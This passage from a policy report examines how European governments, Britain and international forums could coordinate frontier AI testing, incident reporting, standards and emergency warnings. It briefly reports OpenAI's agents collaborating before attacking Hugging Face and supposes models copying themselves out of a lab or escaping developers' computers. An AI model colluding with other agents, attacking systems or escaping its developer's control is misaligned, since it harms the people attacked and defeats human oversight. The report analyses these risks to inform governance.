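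There is better evidence that the Network's members are distributing the guidance than that testers follow it. Australia published it on 24 July (Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026)). The guidance is voluntary and mainly intended for outside evaluators who work for governments and businesses. It may matter more in the EU because the Code of Practice requires developers' tests to be valid and reproducible, and following the guidance could help a developer show that its tests are.

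### Sharing incidents

*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating with one another before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A cyber-defence agency might record the attack as a break-in, while an AI regulator might record it as a loss of control. If countries used different categories, nobody could add up their figures to see whether such incidents were becoming more common.

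A common form would need separate entries for the cause, the harm so far and the harm that could still follow. It should also name the model and its version, describe the active safeguards, and state who may see the report. The OECD did some of this work in 2024, when it distinguished incidents, in which AI has led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. For example, a theft of model weights might start as a hazard and become an incident once somebody used the model in an attack. In 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework with 29 criteria.

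Other fields have had shared systems for classifying or reporting incidents for decades. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard classification of nuclear incidents and the international health rules that require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. These let governments interpret a warning without first agreeing on what the words mean. Mengesha acknowledges that AI incidents are harder to classify. For instance, if a model copied itself out of a laboratory but then failed to improve itself, experts could disagree about how serious that was.

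The signatories of the Paris Call for AI safety and security of November 2026 (published by the Dutch government as the Paris Declaration) want rapid alerts that build on existing arrangements, such as those for cyber-attacks. For example, a developer could alert a contact point in its own country, which would classify the incident and warn the other signatories. They would then check whether anyone in their countries was using the affected model. But the signatories have not set up contact points or set deadlines. The European Commission has not signed the call, although its AI Office receives the incident reports that developers in the EU must file by law.

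The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework has a different purpose. The OECD, which launched it in February 2025, asks companies to answer a voluntary questionnaire with seven parts:

- how they identify and evaluate risks
- how they manage risks and protect information
- what they publish about their AI systems
- how they organise oversight and handle incidents
- how they help people recognise AI-generated content
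- what safety research they fund
- how their work serves wider public interests

The OECD publishes companies' answers but does not audit them. A government can use them to compare procedures, but not to learn promptly of an incident such as the theft of a model.

Secrecy will limit even a well-designed system. A detailed incident report can show other attackers how to repeat an attack, and may contain trade secrets. Intelligence services usually share information on the condition that the recipient gets their consent before passing it on, so Britain could know about a threat from an American source and be unable to warn France. Testing methods can be secret too. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose even the metrics in its confidential framework for reviewing models.

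The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators if both sides have agreed on how to protect it. However, UK AISI is not a regulator, so Britain might have to name another body to receive the information or negotiate a separate arrangement.

The Canadian institute suggests a compromise for test results in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry, ISED. Evaluators would explain their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous details, such as test questions about biological weapons, according to UK AISI's summary of the proposal. The same approach could work for incidents, with a short public notice and a confidential annex for agencies that need the technical details.

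### What technical standards can connect

Two countries with different laws can still refer to the same technical standard. Faveri and colleagues count this as a form of regulatory interoperability, meaning deliberate overlap between rules. They cite a collection of more than 1,400 AI-related standards that countries could draw on.

The main international AI standards come from a joint committee of ISO and IEC, two organisations whose members are national standards bodies. The best-known, ISO/IEC 42001 of December 2023, describes how a company should manage its AI work. Auditors can certify companies that follow it, and one certified Anthropic in January 2025. The certificate shows that Anthropic has certain procedures, but not whether its Mythos model can break into a company network.

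A joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC is writing standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has officially listed a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers. The two organisations missed their 2025 deadline. In October 2025 they adopted faster procedures, and a draft standard on quality management went out for public comment. They aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

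These standards are for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. The Act also allows for standards on frontier developers' duties. Until those exist, developers can rely on the Code of Practice, which gives them less legal certainty than standards would.

Although Britain has left the EU, the British Standards Institution (unrelated to the German BSI) is still a member of CEN and CENELEC, and it also represents Britain in ISO. Its membership of CEN and CENELEC allows its experts to help write the European standards, but also requires it to adopt them as British standards and withdraw any of its own that conflict. Britain may therefore end up with the same technical standards for high-risk AI as the EU, but without the AI Act. Companies there will be free to ignore the standards unless a British law or a customer requires them.

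Standards are less suited to specifying the frontier tests themselves, because they usually take years to write. A token limit that was sensible at the start could be far too low by publication. A standard format for reporting results would stay useful for longer. If every institute had to state the budget, number of attempts and active safeguards for each test, the tests could change each month and the results could still be compared.

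### What mutual recognition would require

The EU and Britain recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories under their trade agreement. They have no general agreement to recognise each other's product tests, although Britain unilaterally accepts many goods with the EU's CE mark. The AI Act would allow British organisations to certify high-risk systems for the EU market, but only if the EU and Britain reached an agreement on this.

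Frontier models pose a more basic problem, because there is no certificate to recognise. Under Article 55, the developer evaluates its own model, and the AI Office decides whether the developer has done enough. UK AISI's results are not an official approval, but the AI Office can consider them as evidence without a treaty.

A formal agreement would first require competent and independent assessors. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations, calls for evaluators who work inside AI companies to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer, and no payment that depends on the findings. State institutes meet the last two conditions more easily than private firms. But UK AISI depends on developers for access, so a foreign regulator would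 want to know whether it had agreed to withhold anything.

The tests would also need to be equivalent, though not identical. Two institutes could test the same model without seeing each other's scores, then explain any differences, much as the three teams did in 2024. They would have to repeat this regularly and test for dangerous abilities as well as school maths.

Somebody also has to be liable if a recognised test misses a danger. UK AISI would be unlikely to agree to compensate German victims of an attack that used a model it had tested. The simplest solution would be to leave the responsibility with the developer, even when a foreign test supports its case.

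Finally, each side would need a quick way to withdraw its trust, for instance if the other's institute lost access to a developer or made a serious mistake. Recognition should also lapse when the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

Critics can object that mutual recognition spreads the errors of the laxest assessor. Suppose institute A misses 10 per cent of dangerous models and institute B misses 30 per cent. If each market requires its own test, 10 per cent of dangerous models get into A's market. If one approval counts in both, developers can choose B's test, and 30 per cent get into both markets.

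In a similar case from aviation, European regulators had relied heavily on the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose flawed flight controls contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. But the Europeans had kept the right to act alone. They grounded the aircraft in March 2019, a day before the Americans did, and carried out their own review before letting it fly again.

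The aviation case supports recognition only if each side keeps that right and uses it before an accident. Occasional checks would not be enough. If A repeated one in five of B's tests and missed 10 per cent of the dangerous models it tested, it would catch 18 per cent of those B had let through, and the share of dangerous models reaching A's market would fall only from 30 to 24.6 per cent. If A repeated every test and its mistakes were independent of B's, the share would fall to 3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if A tested alone.

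Repeating every test on thousands of recruitment tools would defeat the purpose of accepting another country's results, but only a few companies release frontier models, so the AI Office and UK AISI could each run their own tests for the most dangerous abilities and accept the other's results for the rest. When one of them lacks access to a model, as the AI Office did with Mythos in spring 2026, the other's results are better than nothing, even if they are less reliable than its own would be.

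## Which arrangement could bring the initiatives together?

European governments could most easily coordinate by forming a small coalition that divides testing among the existing institutes and shares warnings about dangerous models. They could start without the United States, but they couldn't force an American developer to show them an unreleased model. Only an arrangement that includes the United States could do that, and in autumn 2026 the US government was arguing against new international bodies for AI.

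### A looser network of institutes

Strengthening the International Network would take the least effort, because it already exists. When Britain became its coordinator in December 2025, UK AISI's interim director wanted to help partners develop "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI" (DSIT, 2025). The members could also circulate warnings. An institute that found a dangerous ability would send the others its result and test settings, a second institute would repeat the test, and each would brief its own government.

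This needs no new law, but the institutes would need developers' permission to share what they learn. Sharing helps less when a single decision can block every institute's access. Suppose four institutes each have a 30 per cent chance of seeing a new model before release. If those chances are independent, at least one institute sees the model in 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76 per cent of cases and can warn the others. Suppose instead that the US government blocks all foreign access half of the time, and that each institute has an independent 60 per cent chance the rest of the time. Each institute still sees 30 per cent of models, but at least one sees the model in only 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴) = 49 per cent of cases.

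Developers and the US government can therefore each cripple the network without being hostile to it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) warns that UK AISI's early access has already come under threat. If the best-connected institute loses its access, the others would gain little from their links to it.

The institutes have something to offer in return. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, which gave developers a chance to fix them. They also think it can prove its value beyond its relationships with frontier developers, for example by testing models whose weights anyone can download. But a network of this kind only produces advice, and its members would still have to decide separately what to do with it.

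### One European institute or a division of labour

A single European institute would have one budget and one team to negotiate with developers. The EU could create it as an agency by passing a regulation, but Britain and Norway would then have no vote on it. Governments could instead found it by treaty, as they did with the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts in the 1970s. That centre is based in Reading, England, and its members include Norway and Türkiye. After Britain left the EU, the centre opened an office in Bonn for its EU-funded work, so a treaty would not remove every difficulty.

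A division of labour would be quicker to arrange. For instance, Britain might lead on testing models for cyber-attack and loss-of-control risks, and Germany on testing whether they could help design pathogens. The lead institute for each risk would ask developers for access on behalf of the others, run the tests and send the results to the EU AI Office, which could use them as evidence under the AI Act. The July 2026 agreement between France and Germany is a modest start, since it commits their institutes to cooperate.

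Any government could undermine either version by withholding secret information or its best staff. A full merger would also remove the kind of back-up that UK AISI provided in the case of Mythos. Under a division of labour, a second institute could still repeat the most important tests. That seems a good reason to prefer a division of labour to a merger, even though some work would be duplicated.

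Neither version solves the problem of access to frontier AI, the central concern of *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026). An independent group of experts wrote the strategy between May and September 2026 to prepare Europe for AI that could reshape its economy and society. Europe could guarantee access by securing foreign models or building its own, and the strategy concentrates on foreign models because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. For comparison, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) puts private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion, more than a thousand times UK AISI's annual budget.

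Guaranteed access can mean continued use of a model after its release, which a hospital or a bank wants, or access before release, which a testing institute needs. A government could negotiate the first and still not get the second. Either guarantee would also need to survive commercial trouble and an American order like the one of June 2026. In a paper presented by the University of Surrey, Rogoyski and Woodward warn that access could end because some frontier developers depend on huge investment. European governments would therefore want something that developers or Washington would be reluctant to lose.

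### A coalition of middle powers

A group of countries has more to bargain with than any one of them. In August 2026, *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, recommended that Britain pursue "coalitions of the willing" on different subjects, including during its G20 presidency. Two months later, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) found that middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate, and urged Britain to help. Chatham House defines a middle power as any country of international influence other than the United States and China. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school in Cambridge, similarly argues for small, trusted coalitions whose members have complementary strengths.

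Britain, France, Germany and Canada would be natural founders, since Britain announced in April that it would work with the other three on AI security. They could begin by agreeing on a few capability thresholds and on tests for whether a model has crossed them. Each would name a contact point that can be reached at any hour. A warning from one member would automatically lead to a meeting, where the governments would decide on joint demands to the developer, such as stronger safeguards before it sells the model in their countries.

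The members would need legal power to back up those demands. The EU has this power over models on its market, but Britain would have to pass a law. Some members also have industrial leverage. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But withholding the machines would be a poor response to an emergency, because it would slow production of future chips and do nothing about a model that already exists. The United States could also retaliate, because the machines contain American parts.

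The United States could weaken the coalition by offering its members separate deals. Reuters reported in April that five American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Another paper from Chatham House, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), lists aligning with one of the two AI superpowers as a possible strategy, alongside specialising in one part of the supply chain. A country that aligned with the United States might hesitate to join demands that annoyed Washington.

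Rogoyski and Woodward also describe how the alternatives to American models could disappear. A government that loses access to an American model can switch to one with published weights, but many of these are Chinese. The United States has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open models at home. If it asked its allies to do the same, the University of Surrey notes, one government would control both a country's main supply and its fallback.

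Sebastian Mallaby, who recently wrote a book about Google DeepMind, argues in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that Europe will have to follow the American lead on regulation. If he is right, a coalition would mostly adjust to decisions made elsewhere. But Brookings observes that middle powers join a framework run by Washington by default when they have not built a complementary one of their own. A coalition could change that without breaking with the United States. Britain signed both the Paris Call and the San Francisco Declaration, and in April its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, insisted that working with middle powers would not weaken the American relationship.

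### What the G20 and the G7 can do

Burnham wants a broader agreement, and Britain takes over the G20 presidency in December 2026. Negotiations would probably begin with UK AISI's technical standards, which officials and ministers would turn into a draft agreement during 2027. Leaders would adopt it that November, and each government would then carry it out under its own laws.

The closest precedent is the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created from an existing forum at their London summit in April 2009. It has no legal power over its members, but it agrees on standards that national regulators apply to banks. An AI version could work in much the same way in countries where a regulator has authority over developers. Britain has no such regulator, so it would be asking other countries to apply standards that it could not yet enforce at home.

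The G20's membership also fits Europe's initiatives badly. Eight of its 19 member countries have signed the Finnish-Norwegian Call or the Paris Call: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Africa and Türkiye. Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed both but are not individual members. The EU can speak for Finland and the Netherlands on some subjects, but Norway would need an invitation from Britain.

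The G20 works by consensus, so any member can hold up a text. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported that at the start of September, before a two-day G20 meeting in North Carolina, the White House did not want members to create new institutions for governing AI. Canada intended to argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. In the same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board told finance ministers that cyber risk from AI was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

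Some negotiation with the United States may be possible. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration that wanted the world to follow its lead while its own officials disagreed. Burnham planned to promise Trump a "measured" approach at their first meeting. Stanciuc noted that Trump had acknowledged some of AI's risks, although he had called warnings of an existential threat a "HOAX". The United States could accept common technical standards while still objecting to a new body.

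Britain could also go ahead without American approval. In November 2025, G20 leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg even though the United States boycotted the summit. Stan points out that the G20 can't compel anybody, but governments cite its language when they act at home. A declaration without American support could still influence other members, though it would do little to open American laboratories.

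The G7 is smaller and can meet faster. Its members are the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, and the EU also takes part. The G7's best-developed tool for AI safety, the Hiroshima code with its voluntary company reports, predates the leaders' meeting that France hosted at Evian in June 2026. CEPA also mentions an AI safety project led by Japan. Five months after Evian, only four of the seven countries signed the Paris Call, so even this small group did not act together.

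The G7 could still host an alert line between governments, because it includes the United States, where most leading developers are based. It would be poorly suited to anything more ambitious in 2027, when the United States takes over the presidency. It also excludes China. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) gave little reason to expect the United States and China to settle their differences in a larger forum.

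### The UN and a new institution

Every country has a seat in the United Nations, so it is the obvious place to include the states that the smaller forums leave out. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies that deal only with non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise the research each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments, companies and researchers. The Assembly scheduled its first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

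CEPA reports that the panel recently released a set of principles and standards. The panel could help governments agree on what a capability threshold means, and the Dialogue could give countries without a testing institute a say in the matter. But neither has laboratories or a right to see unreleased models. The United States also voted against appointing the panel's members, whom the Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the UN has the speed and technical capacity to keep up with the technology.

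The Security Council has much more authority. It can meet within hours and adopt decisions that bind every UN member. The Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, but a discussion creates no obligations. It could hold an emergency debate about a dangerous model, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution, so it could not order an American developer to do anything the US government opposed.

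| Forum | What it could host | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | A shared scientific account of thresholds | No access to unreleased models |
| UN Global Dialogue | Consultation with all countries | No power to bind governments |
| UN Security Council | An emergency meeting or a binding order | Veto by five permanent members |
| G7 | An alert line between governments | No China; American presidency in 2027 |
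| G20 | Common standards and a political agreement | Consensus; American opposition to new bodies |

The Finnish-Norwegian Call only outlines a new institution. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) offers a more detailed design. It reviews earlier proposals and recommends a "conditional" treaty, under which developers could continue to train models as before if they used less than a set amount of computation. Above that threshold, auditors would examine the model, the developer's security and its internal management. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

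Such a treaty would need more authority than the other four designs. Members would have to pass laws that open their companies to inspectors. The inspectors would need access to models during training and would have to know where large amounts of computing power are in use, since a developer could otherwise hide a training run. Wilkinson and colleagues expect both leading powers to refuse, the United States because it can regulate its own companies without a treaty, and China because it cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes.

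Even an established inspectorate can fail when a government refuses to cooperate. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. The government refused, and the agency could only refer the case to the UN Security Council. An AI inspectorate would face the same difficulty with a permanent member of the Council, which could veto any penalty.

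The IAEA example also suggests that verification can be useful without enforcement. The agency's inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, which alerted other governments to a problem. An AI institution that could verify but not enforce would give its members a similar warning. It would first need to be able to inspect the relevant laboratories, which again depends on the US and Chinese governments.

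### Whether progress needs a crisis

Chatham House's 2026 publications seem to disagree about how much governments can achieve in the meantime. In February, *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted that the New Delhi summit would achieve little and that smaller and regional meetings would achieve more. In March, Wilkinson and colleagues went further, arguing that better-designed summits could not overcome the conflicts of interest at the frontier and that rapid progress might come only after a crisis. But in December, Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argued that Britain could use the G20 to lead on guardrails against a loss of control, provided it won the support of the United States and China.

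Krasodomski also co-wrote the March paper, and the two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Both hold that a global agreement needs the two leading powers. They differ on how soon those powers might agree, and much happened between March and December, including the Mythos affair and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. By the end of November, Burnham was warning that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). But concern in European capitals does not amount to agreement between Washington and Beijing. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, Mathis (2026) found that observers doubted the two countries had the will to cooperate, partly because the countries worry about different things.

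The March paper's historical cases are more useful than its prediction because they suggest that new arrangements can build on existing institutions. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents within five months, and it took effect a month later. The IAEA hosted the negotiations, and negotiators could draw on guidelines it had published the year before. The Financial Stability Board also grew out of an older forum. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning that a crisis may also lead to poor cooperation.

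They therefore recommend that governments prepare now by drafting treaties with agreed limits and giving their AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies. Governments would also decide which events trigger that role and set up private channels between rival governments. Chatham House says such "dormant" arrangements can help decision-makers act quickly when they have little time.

Waiting for the right moment is risky because an AI accident might be too small to change anyone's mind or too large to repair, and governments might disagree about what caused it. Preparation is still worthwhile, because the work is much the same whether agreement comes through a crisis or through patient diplomacy. Britain could use 2027 to agree on definitions, contact points and a draft treaty, even if leaders sign only a general statement in November.

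### A dangerous model with no European access

Suppose that in June 2027 an American developer finds that its new model can carry out a complete attack on a power grid without human help. European governments have already agreed to treat this ability as a threshold. The developer is using the model internally and plans to release it in the United States and Europe eight weeks later. No European government has had access to the model.

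Under the arrangements of December 2026, the US government might see the model about four weeks before release if the developer follows Trump's voluntary procedure. UK AISI would learn of the danger early only if somebody chose to tell it. The AI Office may already know the model exists, because the developer must notify it about very large models bound for the EU market. But a developer that has signed the Code of Practice sends its safety report only around the time of release, so the EU might not learn about the dangerous ability until week eight.

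The table shows estimates of what each design would change. The times for the G7 and the G20 are based on earlier emergencies. G7 leaders met by video on the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and G20 leaders did so 15 days after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic.

| Design | When Europe would learn | Who could act | How fast after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser network | When the developer or the American institute tells a member; otherwise around week 8 | Each government separately | Shared advice within days |
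| European institute or division of labour | In the first days if its access agreement covers internal tests; otherwise around week 8 | The Commission on the EU market; Britain could only make requests | Assessment within days; a legal order probably within weeks |
| Middle-power coalition | As soon as one member knows, plus about a day | Members together, in their own markets | Joint demands within about a week |
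| G7 or G20 agreement | When Washington tells its partners, perhaps in week 4 | The US government, under pressure from the others | G7 within a day; G20 in about two weeks |
| New institution, with the US | Within days, if developers must report | Inspectors could order a pause, which Washington would enforce | Days |
| New institution, without the US | No earlier than under a coalition | Members, in their own markets | About a week |

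Only an institution that includes the United States would reliably give Europeans both early warning and a way to stop the model's internal use, but it is the design least likely to exist by June 2027. Under the other designs, a warning in the first week would give European governments seven weeks to negotiate before the release. If the warning came only in week eight, the Commission could still restrict the model in the EU, but only after or just before the launch.

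A warning would be valuable even to a government that has no power over the developer. Cyber-security agencies could tell grid operators which weaknesses to fix and ask them to watch for attacks. To do this, the agencies need to know what kind of attack the model can carry out, but they don't need its weights or to settle who may pause its training. The developer would probably find it easier to share this information than the model itself.

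The result would be different if the danger came from internal use. If the model escaped from the developer's computers on the second day, or thieves copied its weights, a ban on sales in Europe would be irrelevant. Only the developer and the US government could cut off the model's access to computers in the first hours, while European agencies would be limited to defending their own networks. A coalition could help by sharing what each country observed.

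Each design also depends on somebody recognising that the model has crossed the threshold. The developer might test it with too little compute and underestimate its capabilities, or dispute the result because the developer wants to release the model on time. An institute with access to the model could repeat the test, but otherwise European governments would have to decide how much to do based on one unconfirmed report. A coalition could agree beforehand, for example, that a credible warning is enough to call a meeting and alert grid operators, but that restricting sales requires a second test.

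### Agreements without the United States or China

An agreement without the United States would leave out the government with the most direct control over this scenario. It could still be worth having because members would get common definitions, a tested alert system and a stronger position when American companies want to sell to them. They would also have a text ready if the US government later decided to join. These benefits are modest, but the agreement would also cost fairly little because existing institutes would do most of the work.

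The treaty banning nuclear tests is an encouraging precedent. It opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Its organisation still runs a worldwide monitoring network, which has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. The comparison is limited because instruments can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent, whereas nobody can detect from Europe that a model in a Californian data centre has learned to attack a power grid.

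China's absence would cause a different problem. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so European institutes can test those models without permission. The institutes could find a dangerous ability quickly, but by then anyone could have downloaded the model. Europeans would therefore want China to promise testing before publication, whereas they mainly need access and early warning from the United States. They could negotiate the two agreements separately, and either would be useful without the other.

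The main danger of a smaller agreement is that developers or the US government could respond by withholding new models from its members. This happened to all of Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026 without any such agreement, so staying out would not protect a country. Members can reduce the risk by asking first for warnings and standard test reports, which require little of a developer, and reserving sales restrictions for models that have crossed a threshold. If they began by demanding inspections and a right to pause training, a developer would have a stronger reason to launch elsewhere.
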